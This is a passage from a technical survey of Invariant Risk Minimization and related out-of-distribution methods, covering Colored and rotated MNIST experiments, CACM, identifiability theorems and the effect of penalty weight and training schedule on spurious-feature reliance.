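The table gives the test error in per cent, averaged over ten runs, for three amounts of training data. A network that used shape perfectly would have an error of 0% in the selection version and 25% in the others.

| Version | ERM, 1,000 images | IRM, 1,000 | ERM, 10,000 | IRM, 10,000 | ERM, 60,000 | IRM, 60,000 |
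|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 47.3 | 42.8 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Effect | 78.0 | 77.1 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 72.0 | 32.8 |
| Hidden cause | 65.2 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| Mixed | 65.4 | 67.0 | 62.1 | 51.5 | 59.7 | 32.8 |

In the selection version, both methods improve steadily with more data and neither is consistently ahead. In the other three versions, more data helps ERM little or not at all, while IRM needs thousands of images before it gains any real advantage. IRM's error of 44.9% in the hidden-cause version is only slightly better than guessing.

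These results also give some evidence about how a strong penalty performs when the labels are clean. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight by validation on the training environments, the same rule under which IRM lost its advantage in DomainBed. But they considered only weights between 10,000 and 100,000, so validation couldn't select a weight that switched the penalty off. In the selection version with 60,000 images, the strongly penalised networks had an error rate 1.5 percentage points higher than ERM's, just under two standard errors of the difference. Ahuja and colleagues also trained ERM for much longer, so the penalty may not have caused the gap.

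Overlap between environments matters for IRM even with the right representation. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of photographs of birds in one environment and sketches in another. If the features of the two lie in different parts of the feature space, we can't expect IRM to help. If the features overlap, Ahuja and colleagues suggest training one ERM model on each environment and treating strong disagreement between the models as a sign that they rely on spurious correlations. This test needs the overlap, since models trained separately at 15° and 60° would disagree on many digits simply because each has seen only one angle.

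### Colour and rotation in one dataset

Real data can combine both kinds of shift. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, built a dataset in which the digits' colour and angle change together. It keeps the two classes and the 25% label flips of Colored MNIST, and has three environments:

| Environment | Angle | Colour agrees with label |
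|---|---|---|
| Training, first | 15° | 90% |
| Training, second | 60° | 80% |
| Test | 90° | 10% |

The researchers also ran versions with only the colour shift and only the rotation. All methods used a small fully connected network, trained for 5,000 steps. For each method, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, repeated the search three times, and used labelled data from the test environment to choose the settings. Their method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), matches its penalty to the kind of shift. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with standard errors.

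| Method | Colour only | Rotation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 ± 1.6 | 61.9 ± 0.5 | 25.2 ± 1.3 |
| IRM | 50.0 ± 0.1 | 61.2 ± 0.3 | 39.6 ± 6.7 |
| CACM | 70.4 ± 0.5 | 62.4 ± 0.4 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |
| Random guessing (theoretical) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Perfect use of shape (theoretical) | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The rotation result is a useful check on the explanation above, because a quarter of the labels are wrong at every angle. ERM and IRM still tie. The flip rate is the same everywhere, so a network that reads shapes with 75% confidence is optimal at both training angles, and ERM can find it unaided. What matters is that the relation between shape and label is stable, and clean labels are only one way to get that. Correcting for the flips, an accuracy of 61.9% means that ERM assigned about 74% of the digits to the right class. (Confusing 6 with 9 costs nothing here, as both belong to the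 class for 5–9.)

IRM's score on colour alone is probably too low to represent the method, so the 20-point gap between CACM and IRM overstates the difference between them. A network that gives the same answer for every image would get the same score, which is well below the 66.9% in the original experiment. Kaur and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. According to the calculation for Colored MNIST, the best simple rule follows shape only when the weight is above about 22, so only 100 was large enough. The original experiment used a weight about 900 times larger than 100.

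When both colour and rotation shift, ERM and IRM do worse than guessing, as do the 13 other existing methods in the study. CACM reaches 54.1%, only 4 points better than guessing. If it ignored colour, that accuracy would mean it classified 58% of the shapes correctly, compared with 75% in the rotation-only version. So either it still uses colour or it classifies the rotated digits less accurately than it did in the rotation-only version.

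IRM leads ERM by 14 points on the combined task, but this is only about two standard errors, and IRM's three repetitions must have differed widely. For example, two at about 46% and one at about 26% would produce the reported figures. In principle IRM should have no lead, because the angle of a training digit reveals its environment. A network can predict the label from colour with 90% confidence when the digit is at 15° and 80% confidence when it is at 60°. This rule has a penalty of zero in both environments and a total loss of 0.83, against 1.125 for the shape rule, so it has a lower IRM objective at every penalty weight. Guo and colleagues' dataset has the same problem, except that colour reveals the environment. Rotation therefore adds a second difficulty and also removes the evidence that let IRM reject colour.

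### A theorem about fixed constraints

Kaur and colleagues explain such results with a theorem. They call an irrelevant property of the input, such as colour or angle, an *attribute* $A$, and write $X_c$ for the features that cause the label, such as the digit's shape. They distinguish four ways an attribute can relate to the label, and use causal diagrams to derive which independence conditions $X_c$ satisfies in each.

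| Relation of attribute to label | Example | Is $X_c$ independent of $A$? | Is $X_c$ independent of $A$ given the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Angle in Rotated MNIST | Yes | Yes |
| Causal: the label affects the attribute | Colour in Colored MNIST | No | Yes |
| Confounded: both have a hidden common cause | Region in satellite images of land use | Yes | No |
| Selected: both affect which examples enter the data | Colour in the selection version above | No | Yes |

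The coloured digits illustrate the second row. Shape and colour point to the same class in 65% or 70% of the training images, so they are not independent. A penalty that made the features independent of colour would therefore force the network to discard useful information about shape. Among images with the same label, shape and colour are independent, because the recipe flips the label and swaps the colour in separate random draws.

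In the third row, by contrast, looking only at images with the same label creates a link between shape and attribute. Shape and the hidden cause are unrelated across all images, but both influence the label. If an image has label 1 although its shape suggests 0, the hidden cause is a likely explanation, and the attribute that it also influences becomes more likely too.

Neither column has "Yes" in every row. A third candidate, independence between $X_c$ and the environment, holds in the first three rows but fails under selection. Kaur and colleagues conclude that no single independence constraint is valid for all four relations. They also prove that a predictor that breaks even one constraint that $X_c$ satisfies will have a different risk in some environment. From these two results, they conclude that any method with one fixed constraint must fail on some dataset, even if only one attribute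 shifts.

They tested this on artificial data in which $X_c$ is a number between 0 and 1 and each class occupies its own band of values. As predicted, independence given the label worked better on the causal and selected datasets, and plain independence worked better on the confounded one. The confounded dataset isn't a clean test, though, because its hidden cause moves 22.5% of the training labels up by one class but none of the test labels. This changes the relation between $X_c$ and the label, which the theorem assumes stays the same.

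A second test used photographs of toys whose lighting depended on the type of toy, which is a causal relation. The correct constraint gave 85.4% accuracy. Two constraints that are wrong for a causal relation did worse. Requiring plain independence from lighting gave 72.7%, and when the researchers required independence within each environment but not within each class, accuracy fell below 40% as they increased the penalty weight.

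The theorem does not apply to IRM in the way its wording suggests. Kaur and colleagues list IRM's constraint as $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, but their proof considers only constraints that make $X_c$ independent of an attribute or of the environment. The paper also assumes that the probability of the label given $X_c$ is the same in every environment. This is IRM's constraint with $X_c$ as the features, so $X_c$ satisfies it under all four relations. Mahajan and colleagues derive the same condition from a similar causal diagram. The theorem does count against distribution matching, plain or class-wise, because those methods enforce constraints of the kind in the table.

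IRM has difficulty with rotation because its constraint, though valid, still allows features that treat every angle separately. Distribution-matching methods can also gain little from a valid constraint. According to the table, features should be independent of the angle on rotated digits, and MMD, CORAL and DANN all encourage this. They scored between 61.9% and 62.5% in the rotation-only test, against 61.9% for ERM. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are necessary but not sufficient, since a network that gives the same output for every image satisfies all of them.

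### What the adaptive method must be told

Unlike IRM, CACM requires the value of each attribute for each training image, and which of the four relations connects that attribute to the label. If the data don't fit this scheme, the user has to supply a causal diagram. CACM then penalises differences in features between groups of images. For rotation, it compares digits at different angles. For colour, it compares red and green images that have the same label and come from the same environment.

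In the colour test, the other methods received the images and their environments, while CACM also received the colour of each image and the fact that colour was an effect of the label. Anyone with this information could have removed the colour, so CACM's 70.4% does not show that it can reject a shortcut nobody has identified, which is the problem IRM addresses. In the rotation test, all methods had the same information, and CACM beat ERM by half a point, less than one standard error of the difference.

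Kaur and colleagues tried to make the comparison on the artificial causal dataset fairer by using the attribute to define the environments for the other methods. IRM's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.1%, while CACM scored 89.3%. They take this as evidence that a method needs information about how the attribute relates to the label, as well as the attribute's values. But dividing data by an effect of the label is a poor way to help IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance that IRM is designed to find. In the first training environment of Colored MNIST, for example, a red 7 has label 1 with probability 92%, and a green 7 with probability 43%. If all the red digits formed one environment and all the green digits another, the relation between shape and label would differ between environments.

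The data can usually supply only part of the required information. A statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label, but the other three relations can be told apart only under special conditions, such as when all the attributes are recorded and share the same relation to the label. Otherwise the user has to decide which relation holds. Kaur and colleagues argue that this is easier than drawing a full causal diagram, since people often know how a dataset was produced. For example, in tissue images from several hospitals, differences in staining are unrelated to whether a patient has a tumour.

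CACM is less accurate when it is given the wrong relationship for an attribute. On a version of the toy photographs in which lighting and viewing angle both shift, its accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1% when the researchers swapped the two attributes, so that CACM treated lighting as independent and viewing angle as causal. That was still about level with the best other method, at 64.2%. CACM also can't remove the influence of an attribute that nobody recorded.

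### The two shifts across other datasets

The contrast between colour and rotation extends beyond digits. Ye and colleagues estimated diversity shift and correlation shift in existing benchmarks and found that most of the datasets had a substantial amount of only one. They then ran algorithms on both groups of datasets, using a modified version of DomainBed, and found that most algorithms did not do equally well on both. A method's average score across benchmarks therefore depends heavily on how many of each kind are included.

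Ye and colleagues suggest estimating the two shifts first, then choosing an algorithm to match. They also estimated the shifts in variants of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where nobody had designed the shift. The estimate requires labelled examples from the test environment, so it is more useful for interpreting a benchmark than for preparing for an environment without data.

A large correlation shift doesn't guarantee that IRM will help, either. In both the original and selection versions of Colored MNIST, the agreement between colour and label falls from 90% in one training environment to 10% at test, so the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.8. With 60,000 training images, IRM's test error was 39 points lower than ERM's on the original and 1.5 points higher on the selection version. The measure describes how colour relates to the label, but doesn't account for whether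 shape alone determines the label. If shape does, ERM can learn to rely on it without a penalty.

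## What the theorems guarantee and where they find failure

Whether IRM can find the stable feature depends on how many training environments there are, how they differ and how flexible the model is. The original paper gives a guarantee for linear models. Later theorems state more precisely how many environments that guarantee requires, and some show cases where IRM fails however much data it has.

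### The linear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues consider a regression problem in which the label depends on hidden variables $Z_1$, and the observed input mixes these with other hidden variables $Z_2$:

$$Y = Z_1 \cdot \gamma + \varepsilon, \qquad X = S(Z_1, Z_2)$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The matrix $S$ is the same in every environment, and some linear map recovers $Z_1$ from $X$. $Z_2$ may be correlated with $Z_1$ and the noise in any way, and the correlation may change between environments, so $Z_2$ can act as a shortcut.

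Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation $\Phi$, meaning the number of independent features it computes. The guarantee needs more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and they must lie in *linear general position*, a requirement that they differ enough from one another. If a representation then elicits an invariant predictor in training, it does so in every environment.

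With $d = 10$ and $r = 5$, the formula gives $10 - 5 + 2 = 7$. The theorem is worded as "at least" this many environments, but the definition of general position requires strictly more, so the minimum is eight. A representation of rank 1 would need more than 19 environments, and one of rank 2 more than 13.

The proof explains where the number comes from. Let $x$ be the difference between the weights that the learned predictor puts on the inputs and the weights of the correct rule. The learned predictor is optimal on top of $\Phi$ in environment $e$ only if $\Phi$ maps the following vector to zero:

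$$q_e = \mathbb{E}\left[X^e X^{e\top}\right] x - \mathbb{E}\left[X^e \varepsilon^e\right]$$

The vectors that $\Phi$ maps to zero form a space of $d - r$ dimensions, five in the example. General position means that, for any nonzero $x$, the vectors $q_e$ span more than $d - r$ dimensions, so they can't all lie in that space. Therefore $x$ must be zero, and the predictor must be the correct one.

For $m$ environments, confining all the $q_e$ to $d - r$ dimensions imposes $r(m - d + r)$ equations on $x$, which has $d$ free coordinates. With $d = 10$, $r = 5$ and seven environments, there are 10 equations in 10 unknowns, so isolated wrong solutions can exist. With eight environments there are 15 equations, and a wrong solution would be a coincidence. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such coincidences have probability zero for environments picked at random. Real environments may be less varied.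 For example, two random halves of one dataset contribute the same vector twice.

The guarantee's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-variable example, $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, so the formula gives 3, but two environments were enough to identify the right rule.

The theorem requires far more environments than are practical for images. The original Colored MNIST network took 14 × 14 images with two colour channels, or 392 inputs. A linear representation of rank 50 would need about 350 environments, but the experiment had two. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, also point out that nothing connects the rank of $\Phi$ to the objective that IRM minimises. The theorem assumes that training finds an invariant representation of a certain rank, but does not guarantee that it will.

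### One environment more than there are spurious features

Rosenfeld and colleagues replace the number of inputs with the number of features that can mislead. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same class proportions everywhere, and it generates two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim N(y\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

The $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ behave the same way in every environment. The mean and variance of the $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ depend on the environment. The function $f$ loses no information, and there is unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments.

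If $f$ and the representation are linear, the best solution to IRM's constrained problem uses only the invariant features if and only if the number of environments $E$ exceeds the number of environmental features $d_e$, apart from degenerate cases. With five features of each kind, this requires six environments, while the original theorem requires eight. Arjovsky and colleagues had no result for fewer environments than their theorem requires. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that below their own threshold, a predictor that uses environmental features can satisfy IRM's constraint with lower risk than the invariant predictor.

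An example with two environments and two environmental features shows how. Let all variances be 1. The environmental features have means $(2, 1)$ in the first environment and $(1, 2)$ in the second, multiplied by $y$, and a single invariant feature has mean 1. The sum of the two environmental features has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments. The optimal coefficient for a Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, so the sum's coefficient is 3 in both environments and the sum passes IRM's test. The last column gives the accuracy in a new environment with means $(-2, -1)$.

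| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the environmental features | 98% | 2% |
| Both | 99% | 7% |

All three predictors satisfy IRM's constraint, and IRM picks the last because it has the lowest error. ERM restricted to linear predictors picks the same one. In a third environment with means $(1, 1)$, the sum's optimal coefficient would be 2, so the sum would no longer satisfy the constraint.

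The second row is an instance of another of their theorems, which shows that a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and still make fewer errors than the best invariant predictor. In their toy calculations, this remained possible until there were roughly $d_e - d_c$ environments.

How bad this is in practice depends on $d_e$, the number of environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental features than environments. Colored MNIST has one such feature, colour, and two training environments, which is above the threshold. Colour is not Gaussian, but the earlier hand calculation also showed that two environments suffice. Photographs from two countries can differ in vegetation, light, cameras and much else, and many combinations of these would look stable across just two environments.

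### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that passes as invariant in training and turns into ERM elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 environmental features with variance 1, so that a typical example lies about 10 units from the mean of its class and environment. The construction runs:

1. Draw a ball of radius 14 around each of these means in the training environments.
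2. Inside the balls, let the representation output only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, let it output all the features.
4. On top, use the classifier that ERM would learn.

At most four training examples in a million fall outside the balls, and on all the others the predictor is identical to the best invariant one. Its penalty is proportional to the square of the fraction outside, while the error it avoids by using ERM's rule on those examples is proportional to the fraction itself. With enough environmental features and a fixed penalty weight, the objective therefore tends to be lower for this predictor than for the invariant one. The number of samples needed to tell the two apart grows exponentially with $d_e$.

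If there are two training environments and a test environment's mean is at least 34 units from every training mean, the theorem implies that at least 98% of test examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor is ERM. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the predictor's error rate exceeds 95%. The error bound also assumes that ERM's classifier for the environmental features works reasonably well in each training environment.

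The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. A network would have to learn a sharp switch at the edge of regions that contain nearly all its training data, and the proof gives no reason to expect this. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Colour can't cause this failure in Colored MNIST, because the test digits have the same two colours as the training digits.

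Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ERM in the nonlinear case. This is too broad, because in the coloured digits the correlation between colour and label can reverse sharply without any unfamiliar feature values. The conclusion fits rotated digits much better, because IRM's objective doesn't constrain the network at angles absent from training.

Other approaches face the same obstacle. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, gives an upper bound on test error when ordinary training includes a penalty on the size of the model's weights. The bound includes a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, which no training method can reduce. For environments that don't overlap at all, such as idealised digits at different fixed angles, this term alone is about 2.4 times the largest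 possible loss, so the bound is vacuous.

### A two-bit problem that IRMv1 gets wrong

The failures so far affect both the full IRM problem and its practical version, but Kamath and colleagues found one that comes from the practical version's approximation. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, $X_1$ for the shape class and $X_2$ for the colour. Both bits and the label are either $+1$ or $-1$. Shape differs from the label with probability 0.1 in every environment. Colour differs from the label with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.25 in the other, and 0.9 at test. The loss is half the squared error.

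By symmetry it is enough to know the output $a$ when shape and colour both indicate $+1$, and the output $b$ when shape indicates $+1$ and colour $-1$. If colour disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$, the gradient that IRMv1 penalises is zero when

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)a^2 - (0.9 - \beta)a + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)b^2 - (\beta - 0.1)b = 0$$

This equation is linear in $\beta$, so a pair $(a, b)$ that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it in all of them, and adding environments of the same kind rules out no more solutions. Subtracting the equation for one $\beta$ from that for another leaves $(b - a)\,(0.8(a + b) - 1) = 0$. If $a = b$, the solutions are the constant zero and the correct rule, $a = b = 0.8$. If $a + b = 1.25$, there are two more, with outputs of 0.956 and 0.294 in either order. These last two depend on colour, and full IRM excludes them.

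The impostor with $a = 0.956$ is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree, and too cautious when they disagree. IRMv1 checks only whether scaling all the outputs together would help, and the two mistakes cancel in that check. Full IRM compares the average label at each output value, where they don't cancel. The table gives the losses:

| Predictor | Training, first | Training, second | Test |
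|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited penalty weight | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 selects the impostor because the impostor has a lower training loss, and ends up with a higher test loss than ERM. Raising $\lambda$ makes this worse, because the solution moves steadily from ERM's towards the impostor and relies increasingly on colour.

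All three predictors follow shape whenever the bits disagree, so all three classify 90% of the test examples correctly. IRMv1's error here is in its confidence, which can't be detected by measuring accuracy alone.

The original Colored MNIST escapes the problem. Repeating the calculation with other noise levels shows that the two impostors exist only if shape disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time. At the original 25% the equation for them has no real solution, and IRMv1 selects the same predictor as full IRM. The label noise that gives IRM its advantage over ERM also protects IRMv1 from this failure. (The calculation is for squared error. Kamath and colleagues find a similar failure with the logistic loss when shape is wrong 5% of the time.)

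They also trained networks on coloured digits in both settings, with 100 random choices of hyperparameters for each method. On the original task, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the task designed to make IRMv1 fail, the two did about equally well, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 would do worse. The predicted failure became more visible when the network processed shape and colour separately, which makes the setup closer to the two-bit problem.

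### When ERM takes the shortcut

In the two-bit failure, shape is the better clue in training, so ERM already relies on it. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, proves when ERM switches to the shortcut. The model has the same two bits and is trained by logistic regression with a small penalty on the weights. ERM relies on the shortcut when the shortcut's average correlation with the label over the training data exceeds the stable clue's. Each clue's correlation is twice its rate of agreement with the label, minus one.

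| Task | Correlation of shape | Average correlation of colour | Rule that ERM follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Colored MNIST | 0.5 | 0.7 | Colour |
| Failure case of Kamath and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.55 | Shape |
| Colored MNIST without label flips | 1 | 0.7 | Shape |

The spread between environments, on which IRM's penalty depends, doesn't enter Li's condition.

Relying on the shortcut does harm only if the test environment weakens it. The extra error is half the difference between shape's and colour's correlations with the label at test. On the reversed digits, colour's correlation is $-0.8$, so the error is 90% instead of 25%, an increase of 65 percentage points.

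In the last row, ERM gives colour some weight, but always less than shape, so it makes no errors in the model. Real networks classify some digits less confidently than others, and a small weight on colour can make them misclassify an ambiguous digit when the colours are reversed. This may partly explain why ERM still lost some accuracy on the reversed colours when Ramé and colleagues removed the label flips.

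### When invariance is the right goal

Even if training identifies every invariance correctly, IRM can select the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues construct two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to $-1$, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Both rules are invariant, but the relation between the label and the pair of inputs changes between environments, so no invariant predictor uses both.

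How often $X_2$ is zero depends on a parameter $\theta$ between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. The first rule has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, and the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second rule. As $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, $X_2$ is almost always zero and the second rule predicts nothing. Its loss rises only to 0.50 in this example, but the first rule would still have been better in the worst case.

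Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition under which an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. Their *controllability condition* holds for an invariant feature $h(X)$ if every environment in the full set can be modified, without leaving the set, so that the rest of the input adds no information about the label once $h(X)$ is known.

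Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A studio could reproduce the light and wind but replace the grass with a plain screen. The dog would look the same, so a predictor based on its appearance would do equally well in both places. No other predictor could do better in the studio, so every other predictor has a worst case at least as bad as that of the appearance-based one.

The condition depends on which environments the set contains. If every animal is photographed in its habitat, the background stays informative and ignoring it is a mistake. If the set includes photographs taken in total darkness, appearance no longer predicts the label in the same way, and nothing useful is invariant. For coloured digits, shape is the right feature if the set includes an environment with random colours. If colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in every environment, a predictor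 that used colour would do better than one that used only shape, even in the worst case.

To turn this into an objective, Koyama and Yamaguchi also assume that every invariant feature is a function of a single invariant feature. The best predictor then uses the invariant feature with the most information about the label. The example with $X_1$ and $X_2$ violates this assumption because neither input determines the other.

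Koyama and Yamaguchi tested the idea on an extended Colored MNIST, in which a blue channel indicates whether labels contradict shape 25% or 75% of the time. The frequency of blue varies between environments, so a good predictor needs a feature whose distribution changes. The best possible accuracy in the worst environment is 75%. IRM reached 43.0% and ERM 17.6%. Training with a penalty on differences between the environments' gradients, which they derive from their theorem, reached 59.4%.

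Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a result about IRM's own two-level problem. They split the input into $X_1$ and $X_2$ and allow every environment in which the label has the same distribution given $X_1$. Any solution of the problem then has the lowest possible worst-case risk, provided that:

- every representation that is invariant in training is invariant in all environments
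- the training environments together cover all values of $X_1$
- the representation has at least as many dimensions as $X_1$
- for squared error, the distribution of the label changes continuously with $X_1$; for cross-entropy, at least two labels are also possible at every value of $X_1$

The representation can be any continuous function, so the theorem covers nonlinear models, which the original guarantee did not. The theorem avoids the problem of two competing invariances because its set of environments is so large that any relation between $X_2$ and the label fails in at least one of them.

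The theorem depends mainly on its first condition, which assumes what the linear guarantee was meant to prove. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that this condition does not hold in general and that nobody knows what would ensure it in their setting. The theorem also assumes an exact solution and does not cover IRMv1. On rotated digits, the first condition fails because a network can treat each training angle separately and still satisfy the IRM constraint in training. The requirement of at least two possible labels also fails, because most digits are unambiguous. Colored MNIST meets that requirement because 25% of its labels are flipped.

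Kamath and colleagues give a partial answer on the first condition. They describe environments by a parameter, such as the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. If the probabilities vary continuously with the parameter, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the probabilities can follow a different pattern outside the range those environments cover. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, their values on a small range determine them everywhere. For finite sets of inputs and labels, almost any two distinct environments are then enough to identify all the invariances of full IRM. This may be why two environments so often worked in the original experiments, where the environments differed by a simple change in one parameter.

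All these results concern exact distributions. With real samples, the measured rates are slightly off and exact invariance is lost. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with colour disagreement of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and shifted the rates by at most 0.005, as sampling error might. After the shift, the only predictor that met IRMv1's constraint exactly was the constant zero. A finite penalty weight can tolerate such errors, but the weight should grow only as the amount of data grows.

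### What a finite penalty does to a shortcut

With a finite weight, the penalty might remove a shortcut or only weaken it. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, determine which happens using Landau theory, a method from physics for describing how magnetism and similar kinds of order appear or vanish. They expand the training objective around the point where the model ignores the shortcut and examine the lowest-order terms.

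Their simplest model gives a feature the coefficient $w\theta$, the product of two trainable numbers, as in a two-layer linear network. Near zero, the gain from using the feature is quadratic in these numbers. A quadratic penalty can cancel it completely. A quartic penalty is much smaller near zero, so it can shrink the coefficient but never eliminate it. The exact size of the coefficient after training is

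$$|w\theta| = \frac{\max\left(0,\; |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\kappa)}\right)}{m + \lambda_4\kappa}$$

Here $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\kappa$ how much it varies between environments, $m$ the curvature of the loss and $\mu$ the ordinary penalty on large weights. The strengths of the quadratic and quartic penalties are $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$. With the values from one of their experiments ($a = 0.5$, $\kappa = 1$, $m = 2.25$, $\mu = 0.2$), the formula gives:

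| Penalty strength | Coefficient, quadratic penalty | Coefficient, quartic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

IRMv1 is one of the quartic penalties. In this model its gradient in environment $e$ is $-c_e w\theta + q_e (w\theta)^2$, where $c_e = \mathbb{E}[X^eY^e]$ and $q_e = \mathbb{E}[(X^e)^2]$. The lowest-order term in the square of this gradient is $c_e^2 w^2\theta^2$, which has degree four in $w$ and $\theta$ together. This agrees with the hand calculations for the coloured digits, where the colour score shrank in proportion to $1/\lambda$ without reaching zero.

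The next term in IRMv1's penalty is negative when the feature and label are positively correlated, so the penalty can rise and then fall as the coefficient grows. Wang and colleagues therefore predict that a stronger penalty will sometimes make the model use a feature more, and that the coefficient can drop abruptly at large $\lambda$. They observed such irregular behaviour in the two-number model and in small nonlinear networks. The theory is exact only for the simple model, but it holds for other losses and networks near the point where a feature disappears.

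A quadratic penalty can also remove the stable feature if it is too strong. In the example, the shortcut vanishes at a strength of 1.05. A stable feature that predicts equally well but varies a tenth as much would vanish only at 10.5, so strengths between these values remove the shortcut and keep the stable feature. Choosing a strength in this range is harder with little data. In experiments with 256 examples per environment, the penalties damaged stable features at lower strengths than with 8,192, because chance differences between samples make a stable feature look variable. The penalties that most reliably separated stable features from shortcuts used each feature's true variability, which Wang and colleagues note can't be determined from a finite number of training environments without further assumptions.

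## Repairs to the penalty and its training

IRM's poor results could come from its principle or from the way it is trained. On the coloured digits, training explains much of the poor performance. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 54.0% to 68.9% just by training the network with ERM before applying the penalty. Of the repairs below that have published results on the rotated digits, none beats ERM by more than 0.2 points.

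### The path from ERM to the invariant predictor

The three-variable example shows why training is difficult. ERM gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of 1/16 and 15/16, while the invariant predictor gives them 1 and 0. On the straight line between these predictors, the total IRMv1 penalty rises from 0.69 to about 111 before it falls to zero. With a penalty weight of 10,000, gradient descent cannot cross that barrier.

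A curved path avoids it. For each weight $v_2$ on $X_2$, take the weight $v_1$ near the ERM solution's side of the curve that makes the penalty smallest. The total penalty along this path is

$$0.8\,v_2^4$$

which falls steadily as $v_2$ shrinks, and the path ends at the invariant predictor. But it runs along the floor of a narrow valley. At $v_2 = 0.5$ the floor is at $v_1 \approx 0.70$, where the penalty is 0.05, and raising $v_1$ by 0.1 increases the penalty to 44. Gradient descent needs very small steps to stay between such steep walls, so it moves slowly along the floor. The floor also flattens out near the invariant predictor while the training error keeps rising, so training stops a little short.

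The ERM solution lies almost exactly on the valley floor. A run that starts there can follow the valley and so avoid the local minima near $(0, 0)$.

Other problems have more wrong predictors at which training can end. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* analyses a regression with one stable feature, one shortcut and two environments. As in the two-bit problem of Kamath and colleagues, two predictors that use the shortcut also satisfy IRMv1's constraints, and one of them has a lower training error than the right predictor. With a penalty weight of 50,000, most runs of gradient descent did not end at the right predictor.

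### When to switch the penalty on

The original coloured-digit settings keep the penalty weight low for the first 190 of 501 passes through the data, then raise it to about 91,000. To test how much this timing matters, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou trained networks with ERM for 0 to 250 passes, in steps of 50, before switching to one of nine methods, including IRMv1. They tried five penalty weights for each method and used test accuracy to choose the weight and the stopping point.

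Even with that help, all nine methods failed when they started from random weights. The best amount of ERM training varied between methods, and too much could reduce performance by more than 20%. A long ERM phase may hurt because it lets the network memorise the flipped labels, which shrinks the penalty before it can have any effect.

In a second experiment, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou started six methods from a network that had already learned shape from digits without the colour clue. They used the largest penalty weight for each method, but test accuracy still drifted away from its starting value as the networks began to use colour. They suggest that the penalties are too weak or that false solutions also satisfy them.

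For IRMv1, the earlier calculations make both explanations doubtful. With a penalty weight near 100,000, the best simple rule hardly uses colour, and the false solutions that Kamath and colleagues found don't exist at 25% label noise, at least for squared error. Limited data may matter more, because a real network can also lower its training error by memorising individual images.

### Batch size

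The original experiment used all 25,000 images from each training environment at every step. DomainBed uses batches of 8 to 512 images per environment, and half of the batch sizes it draws are 64 or fewer. Under the coloured-digit formula, the derivative that IRMv1 squares to get its penalty is $+0.087$ in one environment and $-0.087$ in the other for the best colour-only rule. The table gives the standard deviation of the random error in that derivative when it is estimated from a single batch.

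| Images per environment | Error, 90% colour agreement | Error, 80% colour agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 512 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 25,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

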